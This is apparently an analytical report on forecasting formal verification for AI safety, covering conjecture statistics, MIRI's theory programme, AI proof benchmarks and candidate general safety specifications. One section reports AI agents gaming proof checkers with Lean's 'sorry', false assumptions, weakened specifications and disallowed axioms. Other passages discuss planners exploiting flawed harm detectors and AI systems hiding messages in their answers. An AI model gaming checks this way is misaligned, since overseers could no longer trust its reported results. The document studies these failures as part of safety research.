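Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a study by AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence for AI forecasting. In 2014 the group listed conjectures it found on Wikipedia, with the dates they were posed and resolved, and it updated the list in 2020. The group analyzed the data with a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from survival statistics that counts an open conjecture as unsolved to date and assumes nothing about what happens afterwards. The share of conjectures still open fell roughly exponentially, with a half-life of 117 years. At that rate, an open conjecture has about a 6% chance of being resolved in any given decade.

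Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, also started from Wikipedia and were able to date 144 conjectures, of which 60 had been resolved and 84 were open. Their simplest model has a rate of 0.01 per year, or about a 10% chance of resolution per decade. This implies an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69 years. The average is not directly comparable with AI Impacts' half-life, but AI Impacts' curve implies an average wait of 169 years.

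Hisano and Sornette concluded that they had too little data, and that mathematics had changed too much, for a meaningful estimate. The number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, roughly in step with the world's population, so most of those on the list are fairly young. They also suspected that the list lacks many conjectures that mathematicians resolved within a few years or decades, because a problem often becomes famous when attempts to solve it fail. Bergal mentions the same bias and adds that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which could make the estimate too optimistic.

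Selecting for difficulty can greatly inflate estimates of how long questions take to answer. Suppose mathematicians pose a hundred questions, answer ninety within five years and then forget those ninety. The other ten become famous and have a half-life of a century. A study of famous conjectures would find a half-life of a century, even though a new question has a 90% chance of being answered within five years. Most lemmas in a safety paper are probably like the ninety, but a theorem about debate or learning that several strong groups have failed to prove is more like the ten.

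Forecasters can also misapply a rate. An article in *New Scientist* used the waiting times of 18 solved problems, and no open ones, to estimate a 50% chance that P versus NP would be resolved by 2024. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Hisano and Sornette responded with an estimate of 41%. They described this as allowing for growth in the number of mathematicians, but it matches the chance of an answer within 53 years of 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the question, at a constant rate of 0.01 per year. By 2012, 41 of those years had passed without an answer, and the same rate gives only an 11% chance for the remaining twelve. The question was still open at the end of 2024.

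These statistics describe mathematics done by people, and they may already be out of date. In July 2026, an AI model resolved a problem from 1939, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. Soon afterwards, Quanta Magazine (2026) described further AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős.

### MIRI's record on alignment theory

In 2017 MIRI began a research programme to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the usual machine learning methods. In December 2019 it reported "steady progress", though its concrete results had been disappointing. A year later, in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI's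 *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI was scaling the work back and looking for other approaches.

Soares did not know whether the cause was MIRI's own execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. The cause matters to a forecaster because another team could avoid MIRI's mistakes but could not make the subject easier. MIRI's small size may also partly explain the slow progress, since it spent only about $7.4 million in 2020. Because MIRI kept most of this research private, outsiders can't easily judge what went wrong.

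Soares also thought the work was moving too slowly given how soon artificial general intelligence might arrive. A group that expected it to arrive much later might have continued. In the terms of the conjecture studies, the programme resembles a problem that was still open when its researchers largely stopped working on it after about three years, so nobody knows how long it would have taken to solve.

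His verdict also did not cover all of MIRI's theory, and the same update praised two public lines of work. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames model agency without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one is considering. Both lines of work produced new definitions and frameworks, whose value is hard to measure and may take a long time to become clear. Cryptographers similarly spent decades revising their definitions of security.

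MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported a larger change. MIRI would continue some technical research, but its top priority was now public communication and policy, because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. In December 2024 a member of its communications team, replying to a post by Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". The change is evidence of how fast MIRI expected AI to advance as much as of how fast theory was moving.

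The 2017 programme is a single failure, which is too little evidence to establish a success rate. A forecaster who began by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely would, after this failure, still give the next such programme a one in three chance of success. A forecaster who began as a sceptic would give it a much lower chance, and there is little evidence in MIRI's record to show which of them is right.

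### Rates and the questions they fit

| Past effort | Rate | Question it fits |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 375 verified lines of C per person-year, or an estimated 1,250 once the tools exist | How much work is a full proof about a program whose purpose is well understood? |
| CompCert and smaller verified systems | 5,000 to 20,000 lines of program and proof per person-year | How much work is a proof whose length someone can estimate? |
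| HACMS | 16 months to a quadcopter that withstood six weeks of remote attack | How soon can a funded team secure a vehicle or plant with existing tools? |
| Kernels and compilers as fields | 30 to 40 years from the first serious attempt or proof to a realistic verified system | How long might a new kind of guarantee take if its tools do not exist? |
| Famous conjectures | 6% to 10% resolved per decade | Will anyone prove a precise theorem that experts have already failed to prove? |
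| MIRI's 2017 programme | No success in about three years, from one case | Will a new theory programme find the definitions it needs? |

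## How much AI speeds up proofs, models and specifications

The people who verified seL4 and CompCert wrote their proofs largely by hand. AI systems can now write many kinds of proof in minutes, so a forecast that assumes the pace of those projects will underestimate how fast formal work will move. But someone also has to state the property, model the system and check the result, and AI has improved much less at these stages than at finding proofs. How much AI speeds up a project therefore depends on how much of the project's time would have gone into proofs.

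### Proofs about code

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) presents 12,504 formal specifications, many more than any earlier benchmark of this kind. In vericoding, an AI model receives only the specification and must write both the program and the proof. In one task, the model must write a function that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The output must contain only zeros and ones, and its value must equal the sum of the inputs' values. On most tasks the model gets five attempts and sees the verifier's error messages between them. It may also simplify its program to make the proof easier.

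The benchmark covers Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier; Verus, a verifier for Rust programs; and Lean. Dafny and Verus pass the proof to an automatic solver, so the model mostly has to supply hints such as invariants. In Lean, the model has to choose the steps of the proof itself. Nine models together solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if any of the nine solved it. The best single model in each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%, respectively.

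Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and some have flawed specifications. Bursuc and colleagues read a sample of successful solutions and judged about 9% of the specifications weaker than intended and another 15% badly translated from another language. The proofs were valid, but roughly a quarter of them were for a different problem from the original one.

Bursuc and colleagues also report that success on an easier task rose from 68% to 96% in just over a year. The task comes from DafnyBench, a set of 782 existing programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) classifies it as annotation completion, because the model only has to add the hints that the verifier needs. The 68% was one model's score in June 2024, whereas the 96% combines the results of several models. The best single model in 2025 scored 89%, so the rise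 for single models was 21 percentage points rather than 28. In June 2026, *AxDafny* (2026) reported 93% for a single system.

Progress in Lean came later and was much faster. Martin Kleppmann wrote in *Prediction* (2025) that a human specialist still had to guide an AI system through a proof, though he expected full automation within a few years. *Running Claude Opus 4.5 on the Verina Benchmark* (January 2026) found that models were still poor at Lean proofs without special tools. By October, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues had solved nearly all the problems in several benchmarks (*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, 2026). They used an off-the-shelf model, Anthropic's Fable 5, with a program that lets it delegate parts of a proof to copies of itself. The hardest proofs required more than 300 copies.

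| Benchmark | Task | Earlier score | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Add the missing hints to 782 programs | 68% (June 2024) | 93% |
| VERINA | Prove that 189 small Lean programs meet their specifications | 5%, then 85% (both 2025) | 100% |
| NTP4VC | Prove 600 statements that arise in verifying industrial software | 3% (early 2026) | 99.5% |
| PutnamBench | Prove 672 problems from a university mathematics competition | 50% (August 2025) | 99.6% |

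The latest scores on VERINA and NTP4VC also include proofs that a statement is false. Nine of the NTP4VC statements were false.

Ganguly and colleagues built a harder test from programming puzzles. An AI agent wrote solutions in Rust, a translator turned them into Lean, and another agent wrote statements about the translated programs. The prover that had solved nearly all the problems in the older benchmarks proved only 52.7% of 2,000 such statements, with 30 minutes for each. Proofs about real code must cover details that don't arise in a mathematical version of the same algorithm. If a program adds two 32-bit numbers, for example, the proof has to show that the sum always fits into 32 bits. An AI system wrote the statements, so some of the 943 that the prover left unresolved may be false.

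Project size is a separate difficulty. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 multi-module software projects with 2,705 specifications in all. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the specifications within the 90-minute limit but completed only 27 projects. There were ten projects that no agent completed. The unproved specifications tended to depend on a few shared invariants that the agent never found, and more attempts at individual proofs would not have supplied them. The seL4 team's effort also went mainly into interrelated invariants. A funder who wants a whole login server verified should therefore give more weight to the share of projects completed than to the share of specifications proved.

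Some of the gains come from the software around a model, not just from better models. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) describes an agent that solved 100 tasks from existing software projects when it ran GPT-5.6 Sol through one coding tool, and 67 when it ran the same model through another. Without the agent, the model solved 93 tasks using the first tool. Ganguly and colleagues did not test their model without the program around it, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the program.

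### Proofs in mathematics

The same system proved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Lean's core checked every proof. Ganguly and colleagues could not rule out that the model had seen informal solutions to some of the competition problems during training. That would make the scores weaker evidence of ability, but the checked proofs would still be correct. The system received every problem as a formal statement, so the scores don't cover the work of writing those statements.

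Research problems are a closer comparison for alignment theory than competition problems. Historically, about 6% to 10% of famous conjectures were resolved per decade, but those rates are probably too low now that AI models solve some open problems. If AI multiplied the yearly rate by ten, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of an answer within a decade would rise to between 45% and 63%. The same AI would help much less with a project like MIRI's, which still lacked the definitions needed to state a theorem.

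### Checking the result

Machine checking was already fast. In Ganguly and colleagues' setup, Lean takes tens of seconds to load its library and then about 0.2 seconds to process a typical request. AI can save almost no time on checking, and it creates some new work because a system pushed to produce proofs may find ways to bypass the checker.

The simplest way for an agent to cheat is to put Lean's placeholder, "sorry", where the proof should be. An agent may also assume something false, from which anything can be proved, or weaken the specification. Bursuc and colleagues wrote scripts to detect these tricks. Ganguly and colleagues let their agents edit only the body of the proof, then checked the result with Comparator, which also features in the 2026 wager on a flawed Lean proof. Such rules affect the scores. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT*, Fable 5 solved 100 tasks under the benchmark's own rules,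 but only 89 of the solutions avoided disallowed axioms.

### Stating the property

Lahiri (2026) explains in *Intent Formalization* that specifications are harder to check than proofs because a machine can compare a program with a specification, but only the user knows whether the specification is right. For example, someone who asks for a program to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 might want 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. Lahiri considers checking specifications the main bottleneck for reliable AI-written code.

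AI can still help write specifications. In one experiment, models wrote postconditions (conditions that a function's output must satisfy) for large Java projects with known bugs. The postconditions caught one in eight of the bugs, including some that an older automatic method had missed. A system called 3DGen turned English descriptions of 20 network data formats into formal specifications and generated verified programs from those specifications. Network formats suit this approach because engineers have already written down what a valid message looks like.

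The clearest measured gain comes from TiCoder, which generates several programs from the same request, looks for inputs that make their outputs differ and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. It measured accuracy rather than time, so it doesn't give a speed-up factor.

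Researchers can partly automate checking a specification if they have examples of correct behaviour. Lahiri describes two measures, soundness and completeness. A specification is sound on a set of tests if it accepts every correct output. Its completeness is the share of deliberately altered, wrong outputs that it rejects. The tank's specification, that the level never exceeds 100 centimetres, accepts every safe level and rejects 105. It also accepts an empty tank, which would lower its completeness score if the engineers had listed an empty tank as a failure. If nobody had thought of that failure, the specification would get a perfect score despite being wrong.

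Experts also miss such faults. Expert reviewers rated an AI-written specification for finding the elements that two lists share as "strong". It required every element of the output to appear in both lists but did not require the output to include every shared element, so a program that always returned an empty list would have passed. In the same evaluation, automatic checks found three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications that people had overlooked.

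Specifications often omit requirements that seem too obvious to write down, such as that the program should finish in a reasonable time. *AxDafny* reports a test on programming-contest problems in which the system produced verified solutions for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty tasks. Only six of those solutions passed the contest's ordinary tests, while 44 ran out of time and two ran out of memory. The proofs were correct, but the specifications included no speed requirement.

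If a trusted program already exists, it can serve as the specification. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) describes agents that rewrite a program to run faster and prove that the new version behaves like the old one. This could speed up many of the slow programs. It would be less useful for a login server, because a new version that behaves like the original would also have any security holes the original had.

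Faster proving also exposes some errors in specifications. In Vero, an agent can submit a proof that no program could meet a given specification, or that several specifications contradict one another. Ye and colleagues found several faults this way that they had missed in their own review. Similarly, proof attempts led people working on seL4 to revise the specification hundreds of times. AI could shorten that cycle from months to days. But the method finds only specifications that are impossible or contradictory, so it would miss one that lets a tank run dry.

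### The price of proofs

A run of *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT* with Anthropic's Opus 5 cost $111 and produced 96 solutions that met the strict rules on axioms, or about $1.16 each. These were single proofs inside projects that people had already specified and organised, so multiplying this price by the number of theorems in a large system would leave out most of the cost.

In *patching all security relevant open source software*, the writer niplav estimated the cost of a much larger task, having AI find and fix most vulnerabilities in open-source code. The median was about $1.9 billion, with a 90% range from $31 million to $168 billion. For comparison, the European Union's Next Generation Internet programme spent about €337 million on open-source software between 2018 and 2025. Because a few very expensive scenarios dominate niplav's mean estimate, it was about $140 billion, more than 70 times the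 median. The spread should therefore matter more to a funder than the median.

The estimate covers patching vulnerabilities, not proving their absence. Proving that a program has no vulnerabilities of a certain kind would probably cost more than searching for the ones an attacker could find, although the proof would not need repeating until the code changed. niplav also left out the cost of setting up the project, paying human reviewers, testing the patches and finding faults that arise when programs interact. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and they can review patches only at human speed. Proofs might help, since a maintainer who distrusts AI-written code could read the specification and use a proof checker to confirm that the code meets it.

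To improve such estimates, *please measure verification burden* asks researchers to report the effort an AI system needs to prove a program correct alongside the effort it needs to write the program. The ratio between the two matters most for large systems. If it stays constant, a program ten times as long takes ten times as much effort to verify, but if it grows with size, large programs may remain impractical to verify however easy a single proof becomes. A rough substitute for this measure is the length of the proofs in Vero, where GPT-5.5 typically wrote about 65 lines of program and 1,077 lines of proof, or 17 lines of proof per line of program. The ratio for seL4 was 27, so AI-written proofs don't look unusually long or short.

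Galois' *High Voltage*, a project with the company Math, Inc., may provide a direct comparison with human effort. It aims to cut verification from person-years to person-days. The team plans to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, the part of Linux that runs encrypted network connections. At the rates measured or estimated for seL4, this would take one person between one and three years. If the team needs 20 working days, it will have worked roughly 10 to 35 times as fast.

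### From faster proofs to faster projects

Suppose a share p of the work on a project becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same. If the whole project used to take one unit of time, the unchanged work still takes 1 − p and the accelerated work now takes p/s. The overall speed-up is therefore

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Programmers know this as Amdahl's law. The inputs in the table are illustrative.

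| Share of work accelerated | 5 times as fast | 20 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| p = 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| p = 0.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |

If proofs make up 60% of the work and AI makes them 20 times as fast, the work as a whole becomes 2.3 times as fast. Making proofs instant would raise that only to 2.5 times, while halving the time that everything else takes would raise it to 4.3 times. As provers improve, money spent on specifications and models therefore saves more time than money spent on better provers.

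For seL4, the proof and its tools took 20 of roughly 23 person-years, so p is about 0.88. If the proof work had been 20 times as fast, the whole project would have been about six times as fast. That estimate is probably too high, because the recorded proof time includes some work on the specification.

Benchmark scores measure how many tasks a system finishes within a limit, but calculating p and s requires the hours people would have spent on those tasks. The share of tasks finished can be much larger than the share of hours they represent, because AI finishes the easy tasks first. Suppose proofs take 90% of a project's time, but the proofs AI can find account for only half of that. The accelerated share is then 45%, and producing those proofs 20 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.7 times as fast. The same could be true of Vero's best agent, even though it proved 87% of the specifications.

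The formula gives a wide range for the verified login server, whose proof would take 16 to 53 person-years at the old rates. Speed-ups of 2.3 to 6.9 would reduce this to between 2 and 23 person-years, or about three months to two years and three months for a team of ten. A team that started in October 2026 would have 15 months until the end of 2027. On the optimistic figures it could finish in time, but it would then still have to persuade the maker of a mainstream operating system to ship the server by default.

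### Whether AI will help with models in time

In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that AI would not make formal verification a workable defence against the most serious AI risks. He expected AI to help with theorem proving, but he thought the hardest problems came earlier, in modelling the world and specifying what counts as harm. He argued that artificial general intelligence would help little with these problems because, by the usual definition, it only matches a human expert. Human experts have already spent millions of hours on physics and biology without producing models good enough for proofs about, for example, how a new virus would affect a human body, so adding many more experts of the same quality might not be enough. He thought superintelligent AI might succeed, but only after the danger had already arrived.

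Dickson pointed to a 2022 simulation to show how far away such models were. It covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A model also needs data about its starting conditions. Researchers at Google had spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes.

The results since 2024 support Dickson's expectation about proofs. They also show that modelling is not always the obstacle, because a translator can produce a model of software automatically. Ganguly and colleagues began with 2,356 programming problems and obtained 2,045 Rust programs whose Lean translations gave the same outputs on every test. The translator is a conventional program rather than an AI system, and it can't yet handle some common features of Rust, such as hash tables. But it didn't require superintelligence, so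 Dickson's argument is a weak objection to a verified login server.

It has more force against guarantees about the physical world. None of the benchmarks described above tests whether an AI system can build a model of an industrial plant or a virus that matches measurements. Models learned from a plant's records, like those for the water treatment plant in 2017, don't offer certainty. But Dickson's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises alone. A thousand times as many expert hours could help a great deal in a field where progress depends on analysis, but would help much less where researchers are waiting for an instrument or an experiment.

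One reply to Dickson was that he had described a harder task than advocates proposed. Proving that a DNA synthesiser will never make anything harmful would require a model of human biology, but proving that it will never make certain listed pathogens requires only the list, a rule for recognising close matches and a model of the machine. This is a good reply, but narrowing the task removes most of the modelling instead of speeding it up. The narrower proof also does not cover dangerous sequences that nobody has listed, which may be the kind that a powerful AI system would design.

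For anything that needs a physical model, the time spent waiting for measurements limits how much AI can help. The company that will hand its treatment plant to an AI controller in five years might need ten years to get a verified model without AI. If 30% of that time goes into measurements, such as recording several seasons of storms, and AI makes the rest 20 times as fast, the model will be ready in about three years and four months. If measurements take 70% of the time, the model will take just over seven years, so the controller will start work without a proof. The company could shorten that wait by installing more sensors now, before it knows how good the provers will be.

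## Whether a general safety specification can be found

A company that gets a model of its treatment plant in time still has to specify what the AI controller must not do. Its engineers can do this because they know most of the ways a plant fails. An AI agent that runs plants, orders chemicals and answers customers can do harm in many more ways, and nobody has a list of them. A general specification would have to rule out all serious harm while leaving the agent free to do useful work. Without the second requirement, a rule against producing any output would be general and precise enough, but it would make the agent useless.

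### From one function to any setting

| Scope | Example of a specification | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One function | The output is in order and contains the same items as the input | Researchers write and prove such specifications routinely |
| One component or protocol | Nobody logs in without valid credentials | Experts have proved comparable properties of kernels, compilers and message handling |
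| One physical system | The water never rises above 100 centimetres | Engineers have proofs that depend on assumptions about the system |
| One open-ended domain | A household robot harms nobody in the home | Researchers have the sentence but no agreed formal version |
| Any setting | An AI system causes no serious harm | Researchers have several disputed candidates |

There are no working examples of safety specifications for open-ended settings, and the sample problems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also get vaguer as the setting becomes open-ended. For an AI system that translates programs from C to Rust, the specification is that the new program behaves like the old one and has none of the security flaws on a given list. For a self-driving car, it is a "rulebook" that ranks rules, so that avoiding a pedestrian can take priority over staying in lane. A smaller set of core rules applies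 when the car meets a situation its designers didn't model. For a household robot, the specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which somebody would still have to turn into mathematics.

Engineers can specify a car's safety partly because they don't have to specify every component. Nobody can formally define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, but a rule can require the car to keep its distance from people. There is no similar shortcut for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. A rule about the advice's real effects requires a world model that predicts what each user will do with it. A rule that forbids only advice the AI system believes to be harmful requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge both difficulties and add that people disagree about borderline cases of harm.

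### Ways to obtain a specification

On their scale from 0 to 7, hand-written rules for limited properties, like the tank's, are at level 3. At level 4, people write the specification in logic, but trained neural networks determine what some of its words refer to. For example, an engineer could write "never harm a person" as a formula and train a network to recognise people and harm. At level 5, an AI system assembles the specification from parts that people have checked, and at level 6, people write a comprehensive one by hand. Level 7 is a specification that "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts".

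A powerful planner would expose the network's mistakes at Level 4, although this level looks like the quickest way to a general specification. Suppose a harm detector wrongly accepts one harmful plan in 10,000. A planner that considers a million harmful plans will find about 100 that pass. If causing harm also makes a plan score better on the planner's objective, the planner will tend to choose one of them. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once someone optimises for it. A general specification therefore has to be accurate in unusual cases as well as typical ones.

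Another approach is reward learning, which searches for a reward function (a formula that scores outcomes) that would explain people's choices. Even with unlimited data, several reward functions usually fit equally well. For example, someone who loses at chess may have wanted to win but played badly, or may have wanted to lose. An algorithm can choose between these explanations only by assuming something about how well people pursue their goals, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many methods are very sensitive to such assumptions.

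They also discuss conditions stricter than safety requires, such as that the AI system has no incentive to influence the outside world or learn about it. Such a condition avoids the need to define harm but rules out most reasons for building the system. Whatever the method, they want a specification that a system can satisfy completely, such as "keep the water below 100 centimetres" rather than "make the water as clean as possible", because this removes the pressure to keep optimising.

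### Candidates for the general end

**A bound on added harm.** One way to write the limit from Ammann's ARIA thesis, which compares acting with doing nothing, is

P(harm if the system acts) ≤ P(harm if it does nothing) + ε

where ε is the largest increase in risk that people will accept. The formula applies in any setting, but only because it leaves the difficult terms blank. It needs a definition of harm, a value for ε, a period of time and a meaning for "nothing". Suppose an AI controller has a 2% chance per year of flooding the street. If doing nothing means leaving the valve shut, a flood is certain and the controller looks excellent. If it means leaving the human operators in charge, and their chance is 1%, the controller doubles the risk. The period matters too, because an agent that adds a one in a million risk with each action has a 63% chance of causing harm over a million independent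 actions.

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define "harm". Sander Beckers, Joseph Halpern and colleagues define it, roughly, as causing an outcome that is worse for someone than a default. This definition is precise once a modeller has chosen the default, but that choice raises the same problem as deciding what "nothing" means. The ARIA thesis treats the choice of ε as a political question, and the programme has sought research on how affected people could deliberate over acceptable risks and how to combine their preferences.

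**A limit on side effects.** Other researchers try to avoid defining harm by measuring how much a system changes the world. In attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed, the designer chooses a set of auxiliary goals. The penalty for an action is the average of

|value of goal i after acting − value of goal i after doing nothing|

where the value is how well the system could still achieve that goal. An action that destroys something useful, or gives the system a great deal of new power, changes many of these values and gets a high penalty. A limit on the total penalty would turn the measure into a specification. The designer still has to choose the goals, the limit and the baseline. A poor baseline can produce perverse results. If a medical system compares the world with one in which it never acted, it can reduce its penalty by curing a patient and then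 letting the patient die.

Some alignment theorists want to formally define what an AI system should aim for and then prove that the system aims for it. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and an AI system play a game in which both receive the same reward but only the person knows what produces it. The AI system's best strategy usually involves learning from the person. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest requiring a proof that the system benefits the person in this game, but the proof would depend on a model of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences.

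Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, has sketched a more ambitious definition. Her ideal agent looks for its precursors, meaning agents who could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. It identifies which of these are the people it should help, infers what they want and pursues that. When inferring a person's goals, it favours simple ones that the person's behaviour achieves much better than random behaviour would. The sketch doesn't settle how to distinguish a user from, say, an engineer who designed the chips. It also assumes that people have goals stable enough to infer. Nobody knows how a real computer could do the calculation.

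Dalrymple and colleagues allow harm to depend on how "a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome". Debate is one way to make that idea definite. An action would be acceptable if a human judge would approve it after two AI systems had argued for and against it as well as possible. In theory, the judge has to check only short arguments. For example, if one system claims that a plant is safe because of a thousand facts, its opponent needs to identify only one that is false.

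The theory assumes that the opponent can find the false step and that the judge can recognise it. Neither is certain when an argument is about ethics or its flaw is spread over many plausible steps. The specification also leaves the choice of judge open, and a proof would need a model of how that judge decides.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) proposes limiting how much information an AI system can communicate through its answers. A verifier would check that an answer is correct and that no other answer is. The system could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would carry at most one bit of hidden information. If a thousand designs met the specification, the choice could carry about ten bits, and a designer could limit the number of bits allowed. This makes it harder for a system to hide a message in its work, but the answer itself can still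 be dangerous, as when the only correct answer is the genome of a known virus.

### The biology-laboratory test

In a comment on Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds challenged advocates of guaranteed safety to specify safety for a biology laboratory in a way that blocks dangerous outcomes but allows Kevin Esvelt's research. Esvelt, an MIT biologist, helped invent gene drives based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A gene drive spreads a genetic change through a wild population, so it could suppress mosquitoes that carry malaria or do lasting ecological damage. Esvelt's research is a good test case because it is legitimate but potentially dangerous, and he has argued for strict safeguards on such work.

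A list of banned pathogens would allow his work but miss any new threat. Omohundro later said that he and Tegmark had instead assumed a list of sequences that a biosafety board had approved. This blocks unknown pathogens, but also every new experiment until the board has examined it. The proof would show that the DNA synthesiser follows the board's decisions, but people would still make the difficult judgements about safety.

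Ammann suggests a test that needs no list. To guarantee that a virus will not infect people, a verifier would model each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether the pair could let the virus in. Each model would cover a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres instead of a whole body. If a virus had 30 proteins and human cells had 3,000 surface proteins, that would make 90,000 checks, far more manageable than simulating 36 trillion cells. But checking proteins in pairs may not be enough. HIV, for example, needs two different human proteins to enter a cell, so a pairwise test would have to flag any viral protein that binds to a human one, even if that pair alone could not let the virus in.

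Ammann recognises that the test would also block some helpful gene therapies. She proposes developing antibodies against each flagged protein and refusing synthesis only where no antibody works. A more serious problem is that the test covers only dangers that involve entering human cells, so it doesn't specify what makes a laboratory safe. It could allow a toxin, a disease of wheat, or a mosquito gene drive that could change an ecosystem, because none of these needs to enter human cells.

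The general candidates do no better. A limit on side effects would forbid releasing a gene drive because a gene drive is meant to cause lasting change, and it would have forbidden eradicating smallpox for the same reason. A bound relative to doing nothing at least accounts for the hundreds of thousands of people malaria kills each year, but it needs a probability of ecological damage that nobody can measure before a release. Formal goals would require deciding whose wishes count, because the researcher, the people near the release site and a neighbouring country might want different things.

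Debate comes closest to what laboratories already do, since a biosafety committee hears arguments and decides case by case. But a verifier can't use the committee's judgement until someone has predicted it in a form that a proof can refer to. All the candidates have difficulty with published results, because a paper on how to make a virus spread more easily harms nobody inside the laboratory, and its effects depend on who reads it.

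A narrow screen can still be useful if it fails the exercise. If it flagged 200 of 10,000 legitimate DNA orders and a specialist needed an hour to review each flagged order, the reviews would take 200 hours. That could be worthwhile to block a pathogen, provided that nobody described the screen as proof that the laboratory was safe.

### Symbols, complex threats and missing data

Dickson gave three reasons to expect failures like these, apart from his doubts about help from AI. He argued first that proofs concern symbols, so they can guarantee only rough approximations of physical behaviour, and only over short periods. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a formal tool to check the onboard software for bugs that could make it fail, but they had no proof about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes a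 fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure only from 50% to 40%.

Ammann agrees that every guarantee is about a model, but says that a model can be reliable without being exact. It has to be sound, meaning that everything it implies is true, even if it leaves a lot out. Suppose the model implies only that a machine's temperature stays below 50 degrees. If the real temperature varies between 20 and 40, the model is imprecise but sound, and it's enough to prove that a part with a melting point of 60 degrees will not melt.

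Omohundro made a similar argument about bridges, which last for decades even though engineers design them with simplified equations. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. One critic replied that design rules work because engineers want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could follow the rules and exploit whatever the rules left out. The objection is strong if an untrusted AI system produces the design. Omohundro accepted that current engineering rules would not withstand powerful adversaries, and wants formal models that include the possible attacks.

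Choosing the model's level of detail is also difficult. In 2024 a container ship lost power and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. Another commenter asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. A model based on fundamental physics would be impossible to analyse. Power sources never fail in an ordinary circuit diagram, so a proof based on one would be easy and meaningless. Omohundro answered that engineers should instead prove a bound on the probability of failure. That is the right kind of claim, but the bound has to come from data about real generators.

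Dickson's point about short periods follows from a calculation in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. If the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a property proved for n steps will hold in the world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. A controller that acts once an hour takes 8,760 steps a year. If ε is one in a million, the property will hold for the year with a probability of at least 99.1%, but if ε is one in 10,000, that lower bound falls to 42%.

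Guarantees that cover only a short period can be enough if a reliable backup exists. Ammann describes a design, similar to the HACMS geofence, in which a verifier checks only that an advanced controller leaves the system in a state from which a simpler controller can keep it safe. In the original tank, opening the valve prevents an overflow from any level up to 100. An AI controller may therefore open or shut the valve freely up to a level of 80, because one step with the valve shut adds only 20 centimetres. Above 80 the backup opens the valve, so no long-range prediction is needed. Nobody has an equivalent of that valve for an escaped pathogen or a dangerous published paper.

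Dickson's second limitation is that the worst threats are too complex to model. His examples include viruses and a chatbot that might spread disinformation. A user could post the chatbot's answer online or put it in a political speech, so a modeller wouldn't know whose minds to include. Even a real photograph can mislead when someone removes its context.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour as a set of possibilities and proving safety for every one of them. This works well when the set is small. A proof about a plant, for example, could cover an operator opening or closing the inlet at any moment. For a chatbot, the set includes every use a person could make of a sentence. Almost any sentence has some harmful use, so no useful answer could be proved safe. Ammann reaches much the same conclusion and calls formal safety for natural language intractable.

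Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world accurately, so accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the system only needs to find one course of events that works and can correct its errors on the way, while a safety proof has to cover every course of events that the specification mentions. The system's predictions may also depend on a neural network that no person can check.

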